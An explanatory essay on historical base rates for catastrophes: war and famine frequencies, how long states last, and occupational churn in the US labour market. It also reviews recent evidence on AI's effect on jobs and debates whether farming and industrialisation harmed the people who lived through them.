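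This does not rule out a fall in the risk of war. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, we would expect about five between then and 2003, and there were five. The data fit a halved rate better than an unchanged one, but there are too few large wars to exclude either. Clauset says much the same in an interview for Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, where he calls himself an optimist and treats his result as an upper limit on how much the risk can have changed.

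If nothing has changed, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance that a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War will occur within a century, or about 13% over 25 years. Extrapolated to larger wars, it gives a median wait of 1,339 years for one with a billion battle deaths. Clauset suggests that the statistics of war must have changed sometime before 1823, since otherwise such a war would probably have happened already. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800.

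Other statisticians searched for a change and found one. They used changepoint analysis, which tests each possible date to see whether separate patterns for the wars before and after it fit better than a single pattern for all of them. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) models battle deaths in wars of all sizes and finds that 1950 is the most likely date. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) finds changes around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. If the change in 1910 was for the worse and the one in 1950 for the better, the World Wars may have been the exception, and the present may be no safer than the nineteenth century.

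Part of the dispute is over whether to divide war deaths by world population. Clauset uses absolute numbers because population has grown so much that dividing by it makes almost any series of wars appear to decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also reports no decline in the raw sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007, though it finds some evidence of a lower risk from 1947.

If a forecaster defines a catastrophe as the death of 1% of humanity, population growth lowers the rate of catastrophic wars even if wars start and grow exactly as they always have. One per cent of humanity was about 23 million people in 1939 and is over 80 million now. Under Clauset's power law, a war three and a half times as deadly is about half as frequent, so wars that kill 1% of humanity should now be about half as common as in 1939, provided civilian deaths rise in step with battle deaths.

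Clauset's data end in 2003. From then until the end of 2025, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the only war between states that clearly passed his threshold for a large one. Extending the data through 2025 gives six such wars in 86 years, or one every 14 years, and lowers the 10% from the fixed-date calculation to about 5%. But armed conflicts of all sizes have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year of its data, which go back to 1946. Most were civil wars, which Clauset leaves out, so the newest figures give some support to both optimists and pessimists.

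### The two halves of the twentieth century

The evidence of a real decline is stronger for famines than for wars. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* compares the two halves of the twentieth century, counting events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. If the rate had not changed, each event would have been equally likely to fall in either half, like a coin toss. For ten famines, the chance that at most one would fall in the second half is (1 + 10) ÷ 2^10, or about 0.01. For six wars, it is (1 + 6) ÷ 2^6, or about 0.11.

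| Kind of event | 1st half | 2nd half | Chance of a fall this large at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famines | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Major wars | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Epidemics | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All three | 16 | 3 | 0.002 |

The fall in wars could plausibly be due to chance, but the fall in famines is hard to explain that way. These probabilities are all underestimates, though, because Steinhardt chose where to divide the century after noticing that a calm began around 1950 or 1960. If someone could have chosen any of five dividing dates and any of the three kinds of event, there would be fifteen possible tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would give a result as extreme as the one for famines by luck about 15% of the time. In practice the tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is probably still several times higher than 1%.

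The coin-toss calculation also treats famines as independent. If some of the nine early famines were caused by the same war or revolution, so that there were only five separate episodes, the comparison would be five against one and the probability would rise to 0.11, the same as for wars.

The early twentieth century is also an unusually bad period to compare with. Since 1500 there have been about 4.9 catastrophes of this size per half-century, and at that rate a half-century would have three or fewer about 28% of the time. That average is probably too low because many early disasters left no record, so the recent calm is likely somewhat more unusual than that.

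A separate count of famines shows a smaller decline. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* (2025), about five new famines began per decade from 1870 to the middle of the twentieth century, and about four per decade after 1950, though famines may be becoming more frequent again. This count includes smaller famines than Steinhardt's, so both counts can be right if famines have become much less deadly but only slightly rarer. Our World in Data likewise reports that the share of the world's population dying in famines fell to very low levels in the second half of the twentieth century. Population growth exaggerates the contrast between the two counts, because the death toll needed to make Steinhardt's list rose with it, from about 1.6 million in 1900 to about 6 million in 2000.

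### Whether the causes will last

Statistics on so few events leave much uncertain, so the forecaster also has to consider why the rate might have fallen and whether the reason will still apply. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt attributes the fall in famines to better production and storage of food, and says the fall in wars is probably due to American dominance. Better farming should last, because fertiliser, high-yield seeds and grain stores don't depend on any one government. A peace that depends on one country's power can end when that country becomes weaker or loses interest, and Steinhardt thinks this may already be happening.

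The two causes are partly linked. The famine researcher Alex de Waal calls the fall in famine deaths one of the great triumphs of our lifetime, but according to the chart site Voronoi, he also warns that future famine will depend largely on war. If American dominance ended and large wars returned, the world could lose some of its progress against famine. A forecaster who treats famine as solved is therefore assuming that large wars won't return.

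Braumoeller argues that more peaceful attitudes may not always lower the risk of war. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it believed that Britain, France and Russia did not want to fight. If those countries had seemed readier for war, Germany might have held back. Nuclear weapons may well have made war between great powers rarer, but they have also made the worst possible war much deadlier, and a count of past wars can reflect only the first effect.

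### The risk to states as they age

The hazard of political breakdown may depend on a state's age as well as the period it exists in. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested this on 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age, researchers divide the number of states that ended by the number that had lasted that long. If 200 states reached their hundredth year and ten of them ended in the next decade, the hazard at that age would be about 0.5% a year.

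The risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years. The pattern appeared in Europe, China and the Americas. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that the team found it again in a second set of 291 societies from Seshat, the databank behind CrisisDB. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman of 42 empires from before 600 CE had reached the opposite result, finding the same risk at age 20 as at age 200, as *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) notes.

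Kemp, who built the dataset that Scheffer's team used, describes "termination" broadly. It can mean a complete collapse of political and economic institutions, a coup that installs a new Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. The dataset's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warns that not all of the endings were disasters. It also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, a 2024 BBC article by Kemp and colleagues, reports that the rise in termination risk with age remained when the team excluded dynasties, so it doesn't seem to come only from changes of ruling family.

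However, some of this pattern could come from which states are in the dataset. A state qualified only if its institutions worked without relying on its ruler's charisma, which would exclude many realms that fell apart when their founder died. States that lasted only a few years are also less likely to have left good records. If states that failed young are missing, young states will look safer than they were, and the hazard will seem to rise with age even if it was constant.

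The evidence for why states might weaken is also limited. The team suggests growing inequality, environmental damage and conflict among elites as causes, and argues that older societies recover more slowly from shocks. For example, the Pueblo farmers of what is now the American Southwest had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time. But Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that data on recovery don't exist for most premodern states.

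It is uncertain whether any of this applies to modern states. The team stopped at 1800 partly because many later states still exist and partly because modern politics works differently. The second reason is more serious, because survival analysis can include states that haven't ended yet. Scheffer told Washington State University that the mechanisms that destabilised past societies remain relevant, but he told Resource that modern technology and economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect. A modern state's age is also hard to define, since Germany, for example, could date from 1871, 1949 or 1990.

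In the team's results, the hazard stops rising at about 200 years, so even if the pattern carries over, passing that age doesn't mean that the United States is due to collapse. As a rough starting point, an average lifespan of 200 years implies a hazard of about 0.5% a year, or a 12% chance that a given state ends within 25 years. Since "ends" includes a change of dynasty, the chance of a violent collapse would be lower.

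### How quickly states end

Some forecasters argue from the history of empires that collapse is usually slow, so a forecast of sudden ruin needs strong evidence. They compare the last date an empire was flourishing with the date historians say it ended, and often find a gap of decades or centuries. The western Roman Empire is the standard example. If they are right, people would often have time to notice a decline and respond.

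The evidence for this is weak because the length of a decline depends mostly on when it began, and historians choose that date in hindsight. The Ottoman Empire's decline lasted 239 years if it began with the failed siege of Vienna in 1683, but only eight if it began when the empire entered the First World War. Kemp notes that even the end dates often stand for longer processes, such as 1177 BCE for a Bronze Age collapse that took decades.

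Many empires have also ended quickly. The Aztec Empire fell within about two years of the Spaniards' arrival in 1519, and few people in 1985 expected the Soviet Union to be gone by the end of 1991. Both collapses had older causes, but these gave little usable warning. Slow endings also tend to come from periods when armies walked and messages travelled by horse, whereas a nuclear war could destroy a government in an afternoon. The history of empires is therefore a reason to expect that some political breakdowns will be slow, but not that mass death will be.

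### Weighting old and recent data

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the long record and the recent calm. A better rule is to start with the long record, separate it by kind of event, and reduce each count only as far as the causes justify:

weighted count = old count × (1 − chance the fall is real and lasting × size of the fall)

The next table applies this to the eleven strict catastrophes since 1500. The percentages are illustrative judgements. The percentage for famines is high because the statistics and the causes both support a real decline. The percentage for wars is lower because the peace may be luck and may not last. For epidemics, antibiotics and vaccines reduce the risk, but air travel increases it.

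| Kind | Old count | Chance the fall is real and lasting | Size of the fall | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famines | 6 | 90% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Epidemics | 3 | 50% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Wars | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

The weighted total is about 5.4 events in 523 years, or 1.0% a year, which gives a 23% chance over 25 years instead of 41%. That chance rises to 25% if the risk of war has not fallen at all, and to 37% if the risk of famine has not fallen. The estimate therefore depends more on whether famines will stay small than on the more widely debated question of whether war has declined. The decline of war matters more for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because the next large war could be unlike any in the count.

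A forecaster can easily adjust the weights until the answer looks right, so they should write down each weight and the reason for it before calculating the total. It also helps to give the result for other starting dates. Counting strict catastrophes from 1900 gives a 56% chance over 25 years, while counting from 1950 gives 13%. Anyone who quotes only one of these figures should be able to justify the starting date without mentioning the result. A date just before a run of disasters or just after the last one is suspicious.

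Another warning sign is a change of method partway through an argument. An optimist might use only the years since 1945 to show that war is rare, and then use all of history to show that new technologies are harmless. A pessimist might take the frequency of disasters from the twentieth century and their severity from the Black Death. Finally, the forecaster can imagine the past in reverse order, with the peaceful decades first and the World Wars last. If they would then have called the recent violence an aberration and gone back to the long record, they have no good reason to rely on the recent calm now.

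## Measuring how much past technologies disrupted work

Economists compare economic disruption across periods by measuring how much the mix of jobs changed in each. Economic reorganisation is harder to count than famines or wars because it usually has no date or death toll. Farming's share of American jobs, for example, shrank over ninety years, so the upheaval can't be assigned to a single year.

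In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) built one of the longest series on occupational churn in the United States to learn what AI might do to work. They combined census records going back to 1880 with later government surveys, sorted jobs into 20 broad groups, such as farming, sales and construction, and used these groups to calculate the churn in each period.

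### Calculating occupational churn

The calculation takes three steps. Find each group's share of all jobs at the start and end of the period, subtract one from the other and drop any minus sign, then add up the results:

churn = |change in group 1| + |change in group 2| + … + |change in group 20|

In an example from Deming and colleagues, sales occupations fell from 10.8% of employment in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4 points. Gains and losses count equally because every point one group loses must go to other groups.

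The next table treats all remaining jobs as a third group, which makes a complete small case.

| Group | 2012 | 2022 | Absolute change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.8% | 9.1% | 1.7 |
| Business | 4.4% | 5.8% | 1.4 |
| All other jobs | 84.8% | 85.1% | 0.3 |
| Churn | | | 3.4 |

Each percentage point that moves between groups appears twice in the churn, once as a loss and once as a gain, so the smallest share of jobs that could have shifted is half the churn, or 1.7% here.

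Churn depends heavily on how many groups jobs are sorted into. Suppose, with invented figures, that the "other" jobs include office work, which fell from 14% to 11%, while the rest rose from 70.8% to 74.1%. Churn is now 1.7 + 1.4 + 3.0 + 3.3 = 9.4 points, nearly three times as much, although the economy is the same. Splitting a group can raise churn but never lower it, so a churn figure means little on its own. Two figures are comparable only if the groups match, so Deming and colleagues had to fit 140 years of changing census job titles into the same 20 groups.

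To give a sense of scale, they imagine an economy of 100 occupations, half with 0.5% of jobs each and half with 1.5%. If the two halves swap places, every occupation's share changes by one percentage point, so churn is 100 points and at least half of all jobs have shifted between occupations.

### The American record since 1880

Churn in the United States was higher in the age of tractors and railways than in the age of computers.

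| Period | Churn | Some of the main shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | Higher than in any decade of the computer era | Farming lost nearly 8 points |
| 1940–1970 | The highest on record | Farming lost over 13 points, transport fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways, and professional and office jobs grew |
| 1990–2017 | The lowest on record | Secretarial and clerical work declined, and managerial jobs grew |
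| 2010–2022 | The highest since the 1970s | Retail sales and office jobs fell, and software and management jobs grew |

Farming's share of jobs fell by about four percentage points a decade in each of the first two periods. The decades after 1940 were more turbulent because many other occupational groups were changing at the same time.

The figure for 1880–1900 is less reliable than the one for 1940–1970. It covers twenty years because the data for 1890 are missing, and twenty years usually contain more change than ten. If the change was spread evenly, each decade had only about half of it, which might alter the comparison with the computer era. Deming and colleagues acknowledge that the twenty-year gap may overstate the pace of change. They add that most people who left farming also had to move to a town, a large disruption that churn doesn't include.

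The length of the period also matters for recent data. The 2010s look calm when churn is measured over the nine years from 2010 to 2019, and churn appears to accelerate when the period is extended to twelve years, ending in 2022. At a steady pace, twelve years would produce about a third more churn than nine. The longer period also includes the pandemic and ends almost exactly when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022. It is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration and practically no evidence about the effect of chatbots on work.

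The two largest declines in the American series were gradual, each taking half a century or more. Farming fell from more than 40% of jobs in 1880 to about 3% in 1970, or about four points a decade. Manual and factory work stayed near 40% until 1960, then fell at about the same rate to 20% by 2010.

New machines spread slowly as well. Inventors had built steam-powered threshing machines by the early 1800s, but American farmers began using steam engines to thresh grain only in the 1860s, and tractors completed the shift to engine power in the 1920s. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879. Twenty years later 3% of American homes had electric light, and in the early 1920s only half of factory capacity ran on electricity. Factories switched slowly partly because owners had to redesign their buildings. A steam-powered factory had to cluster its machines around a heavy central driveshaft,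 while an electric one could spread them out along a production line.

Steam and electricity are standard examples of a general-purpose technology, one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many fields. Deming and colleagues think AI could be another. If so, they expect its effects on work to take decades.

### Automation fears and measured change

Public worry has not predicted churn well. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson created a national commission on technology and automation. According to Deming and colleagues, it recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the coming automation. That automation did not arrive in the form people feared, and a substantially larger share of Americans have jobs now than in 1964. The commission itself was calmer than its recommendation suggests, since its 1966 report concluded that technology eliminates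 jobs but not work.

The next big scare came in the 2010s, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that computers could take over nearly half of American jobs. Journalists and academics repeated the figure thousands of times. Frey and Osborne were estimating what would be technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, but many readers took the figure as a forecast. If those jobs had disappeared within two decades, their share of total employment would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points a decade, over five times as fast as farming's did. The 2010s, up to the pandemic, were among the least disruptive decades for work since 1880.

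Past worries about automation have sometimes been partly right. 1964 was in the middle of the most turbulent period in the series, so people who worried then were right that work was changing quickly, though the mass unemployment they expected didn't happen. The unemployment rate was below 4% by 1966. In the 2010s, people worried about rapid change when there was unusually little of it.

The second scare is still understandable, because churn is measured in points of total employment, so a small occupation can collapse without affecting it much. Retail sales fell from 7.5% of jobs in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, which adds only 1.8 points to churn, but the number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 while the economy gained 19 million jobs. Office and administrative jobs lost 22% of their share of employment between 2012 and 2022, and farming had lost 20 to 25% of its share per decade. A secretary's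 odds of finding the same kind of work were therefore worsening about as fast as a farmhand's once had, but there were far fewer secretaries than there had been farmers.

### What churn leaves out

The broad occupational groups hide changes in the work within them. A typist who learned word processing, then spreadsheets, then online booking may have had three quite different jobs without leaving "office and administrative support". New kinds of work are also counted under old categories. Measured churn could therefore be low in a period when almost everyone's daily tasks changed.

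Churn can also rise when nobody loses or changes a job. Suppose that ten of 100 workers are clerks. Ten women who had not been in paid work become clerks, and everyone else keeps the same job. Clerks go from 10% of jobs to 20 out of 110, or 18.2%, and all other jobs fall from 90% to 81.8%, so churn is 16.4 points. Something like this happened on a large scale in the 1950s and 1960s, when the share of American women in paid work rose quickly.

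Technology was only one of several causes of the high churn in the past. Deming and colleagues also mention mass migration from Europe, longer schooling, the decline in men's employment and women's entry into paid work. The Second World War is another likely cause, since the censuses of 1940 and 1950 fall on either side of it. The series measures the total reorganisation from all these causes and can't separate them, so the amount due to new machines must be smaller.

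Churn doesn't measure unemployment or hardship either. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but churn was highest after 1940, when jobs were mostly plentiful. A young person who leaves a farm for a better-paid factory job adds as much to churn as a ruined farmer who takes the same job. Judging whether people's health and living standards suffered during industrialisation requires separate evidence.

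### The mix of jobs since ChatGPT

Economists at Yale University's Budget Lab have tracked the mix of jobs since ChatGPT came out. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they describe their first results, from October 2025. Over 33 months, the mix had changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and of the internet, but the faster pace had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs that AI could help with most had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from those jobs.

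A year later, the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations still had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

Yale's measure is closely related to churn. According to Friedman, a newsletter writer, the lab used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to build a dissimilarity index that compares the mix of jobs month by month. Churn compares two dates about ten years apart, so the Yale index can show a change much sooner. A dissimilarity index is also usually half the sum of the absolute changes, so churn of 10 points would correspond to an index of 5. Comparing a Yale figure with one from Deming and colleagues without allowing for this, and for the different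 periods and job groups, will make the present look much calmer than it is.

Sampling error has the opposite effect. Both measures use the absolute size of each change, so random errors in the monthly surveys add up instead of cancelling out, and some of the measured change over any short period is noise.

Yale's result is also less reassuring than it first sounds because it compares AI with a calm period. The 1990s, when the internet spread, were among the calmest decades since 1880, and the computer era as a whole was calmer than the decades before it. A slightly faster pace of change could still come from a technology that will eventually matter as much as the tractor. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method might miss a small disruption, but they write that it would detect a large one.

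### Young workers in exposed jobs

Other researchers have looked for early signs that AI is disrupting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do.

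They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment in these firms had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers therefore describe employment in the exposed group as 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

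About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and employment in the exposed ones fell mainly because firms hired fewer people. The 19% is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

US Census Bureau records suggest the same thing. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, looked at workers aged 22 to 24 in each combination of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, their employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because employers hired fewer people. A second Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), followed graduates into whatever work they found. A study of programmers alone would miss a computer science graduate who ends up working in a café.

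Among graduates from the most AI-exposed tenth of college majors, the chance of having a job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13%. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, compares the fall in earnings to the effect of graduating into a severe recession. About half of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail, and half from lower earnings within industries. The gaps shrank over time but didn't close.

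*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) at first seems to contradict this. It found that the unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

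Both results can be right, for three reasons. First, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so first jobs can get worse without unemployment rising. Second, if the most exposed tenth of majors has a tenth of all graduates, a five-point fall in employment among them lowers employment among all graduates by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss. Third, three of Fairlie and Wu's four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release, so their baseline already includes any damage done in 2023 and 2024. That fits with figures from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in which unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points from three years before.

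### How much of this is due to AI

It's hard to say how much of the damage AI has caused. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) notes that before ChatGPT, technology firms were already cutting back and earnings in the most exposed group of majors had begun to weaken. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' troubles between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general fall in job openings.

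Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they found shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revised paper, they add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

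The timing also casts a little doubt on whether AI caused the fall in hiring. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Some employers may have hired less in anticipation, but rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are at least as plausible as explanations for the drop in those first months.

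These explanations work less well for what happened later. The gap in the ADP data kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to help them work. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) also concludes that AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people. AI is probably responsible for part of the decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

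### Why the totals stay calm

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Atkinson and Yamco, also at the Dallas Fed, calculated that if every job lost in this group had added one unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022, or about 170,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

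Even that overstates the effect on unemployment. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from college, and less to layoffs. A student who stays on for a master's degree because jobs are scarce isn't counted as unemployed.

Churn is even less sensitive to this kind of loss because it doesn't distinguish workers by age. Suppose a software firm stops hiring graduates and hires the same number of experienced programmers instead. Programming's share of employment doesn't change, so the firm adds nothing to churn, even though new graduates can no longer get jobs there. The ADP figures illustrate how small the effect on churn can be. If the most exposed fifth of occupations began with 20% of jobs and grew by 4% while total employment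 grew by 6%, its share would fall to 20 × 1.04 ÷ 1.06, or 19.6%. Churn calculated with two groups, exposed and other, would be less than one percentage point. In the same economy, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 11%.

Slow hiring can lead to a large shortfall in jobs without mass layoffs. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would imply. About 700,000 of these jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The rest are jobs that employers would have added if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. This second figure is much less certain, because nobody knows whether the trend would have lasted without AI. Meanwhile, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

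### What early calm says about later decades

Job losses in a few occupations are not a reliable sign of a coming upheaval. Secretaries, typists and similar workers went from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, and most of those years were in the calmest period in the series. If young programmers are like the typists, their trouble could be severe and permanent without spreading to most other workers.

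Totals that show little change are equally poor evidence that no upheaval is coming. In 1883, four years after Edison's light bulb, an economist with perfect data would have found that electricity had not changed the mix of jobs, and in 1899 would probably have found very little change. A technology's early uses can also be a bad guide to its later ones. The Yale researchers think the main risk to jobs may come when firms redesign whole workflows around AI, much as factory owners eventually redesigned their buildings around electric motors. They cite data from the AI company Anthropic showing that automation accounted for 77% of business customers' use of its programming interface, compared with about half of the use of its chatbot.

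The lack of disruption so far should only slightly lower a forecaster's estimate that AI will reorganise work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that nine in ten of the technologies that eventually reorganise work cause little disruption in their first four years, and that all the technologies that never reorganise work also cause little disruption in that time. These figures are invented, but the slow spread of steam and electricity makes the first one plausible. A forecaster who began with a 50% chance that AI would reorganise work should then lower it to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%, after four years of little disruption.

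The pace of past change is more informative. Even with steam, electricity and the petrol engine, the largest declines in the American record were about four percentage points of total employment per decade, and they continued for fifty to ninety years. The claim that AI is a general-purpose technology is therefore enough to support a forecast that it will reorganise work over several decades. But losing half of all jobs in ten years would be about twelve times as fast as anything in the series, so most of the case for that forecast has to rest on how AI differs from earlier technologies.

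## Estimating how often technological revolutions harmed those who lived through them

Occupational churn measures how fast work changed, but not whether people were worse off as a result. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026, treats farming and industry as the two largest technological revolutions in history. It argues that both harmed most of the people they first affected, although they eventually made life much better. Farming brought worse health and shorter lives for about ten thousand years, and industry did damage for about a hundred. If AI is a normal technology in this sense, a bad period will probably come before the benefits.

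The author allows that some inventions helped people almost at once, including vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, and arguably refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. The proposed explanation is that some inventions do good directly, while those that change production or coordination mostly strengthen people who are already powerful. One reader objected that even sanitation did harm where it arrived before better farming, because populations then outgrew their food supply. The author replied that this wasn't obvious without data, and nobody in the discussion supplied any.

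The essay also extrapolates that, since the bad period shrank from ten thousand years to a hundred, the next might last about one. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, and both durations are doubtful. The author's own forecast is more modest, giving 2 to 1 odds (67%) that people will widely agree some part of the transition was clearly harmful, if AI far beyond human ability exists in 2040 and the future is at least moderately good.

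### The skeletons of early farmers

Adult height is a rough measure of childhood health, because hunger and infection slow growth. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 adult skeletons from central and south-east Europe. The first farmers were shorter and lighter than the hunter-gatherers before them, and body size took thousands of years to recover. However, all 52 hunter-gatherers came from two cemeteries three kilometres apart on the Danube, where fish were plentiful, so their unusually good location may explain part of the difference.

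Migration could also explain some of the height difference, since many early farmers in Europe descended from newcomers who may have been genetically shorter. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) accounted for this by comparing the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than expected, relative to people who lived before farming. After a fuller adjustment for ancestry, the gap was 2.8 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, so the estimate is imprecise.

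People became shorter in many parts of the world when they took up farming, but not everywhere. A review, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cites fourteen analyses from several continents in which height fell. But *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in some regions people had been getting shorter before farming began. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops themselves, body size stayed fairly stable. In central and northern Europe, people later became taller at about the time the ability to digest milk spread.

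Height is also an imperfect measure of how well off people were. Early farming populations grew, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that energy that might have made people taller went into fighting disease and having more children. More frequent infection in childhood is still a harm, even if the population grows.

Judging by height alone, ten thousand years seems too long for the bad period. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, people had regained nearly all the lost height by the Iron Age, about 2,500 years ago. That was roughly 4,500 years after the sample's earliest farmers, although only seven of the skeletons are from the Iron Age. It is also hard to say who lived through this revolution. In many regions people gathered wild plants, hunted and grew crops side by side for centuries or millennia, so no single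 generation experienced the whole change to farming.

### Factory work and wages in Britain

The claim that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840 is a large overestimate. The 1841 census report, reproduced on the historical website Vision of Britain, lists 423,626 people of all ages in cotton, wool, silk and flax factories in 1839. Great Britain had about 18.5 million people, so these factories employed about 2.3% of them. Even if other factories employed as many people again, the share would be below 5%.

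The essay's figure is probably the share of workers in manufacturing. In *After 170 years of labour market change*, Britain's Office for National Statistics puts 22% of workers in farming and fishing in 1841 and 33% in services, which leaves 45% for manufacturing, building, mining and everything else. But as Shaw-Taylor (2025) explains in *When did England and Wales industrialise*, manufacturing also includes people who didn't work in factories, such as village blacksmiths and weavers working at home.

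This mistake matters because too few people worked in factories for factory conditions alone to have harmed most of the population. If industry made most people worse off, it must have done so in other ways, such as through lower wages or the spread of disease in towns.

The economic historian Robert Allen made the best-known case that wages lagged. His *Engels' pause* (2009) compared output per worker with the real wage (the wage adjusted for prices).

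| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Friedrich Engels described the English working class in the 1840s, near the end of the pause in wage growth that Allen named after him. In Allen's account, new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose but wages did not. Owners invested much of their profit, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology. Wages then began to rise with output.

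*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes these numbers. Using newer estimates of national output, Crafts found a smaller gap, with output per worker rising by 15.9% from 1770 to 1820 and real earnings by 11.6%. Crafts also found that workers' share of national income hardly changed, while Allen had found a steep fall. Much of the difference comes from prices. British cotton goods became much cheaper, but workers spent a large part of their income on food, so wages rose more relative to the prices of what Britain produced than to the prices of what workers bought. What workers could buy is the better measure of harm, and by that measure wages grew slowly in both accounts.

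Other historians are more optimistic. Crafts mentions two estimates in which real earnings rose by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but doesn't think they are better than the lower ones. Even Allen's figures show a long stagnation rather than a fall, with no growth from 1800 to 1830. So the average worker probably did not become poorer, but some groups, such as handloom weavers, certainly did.

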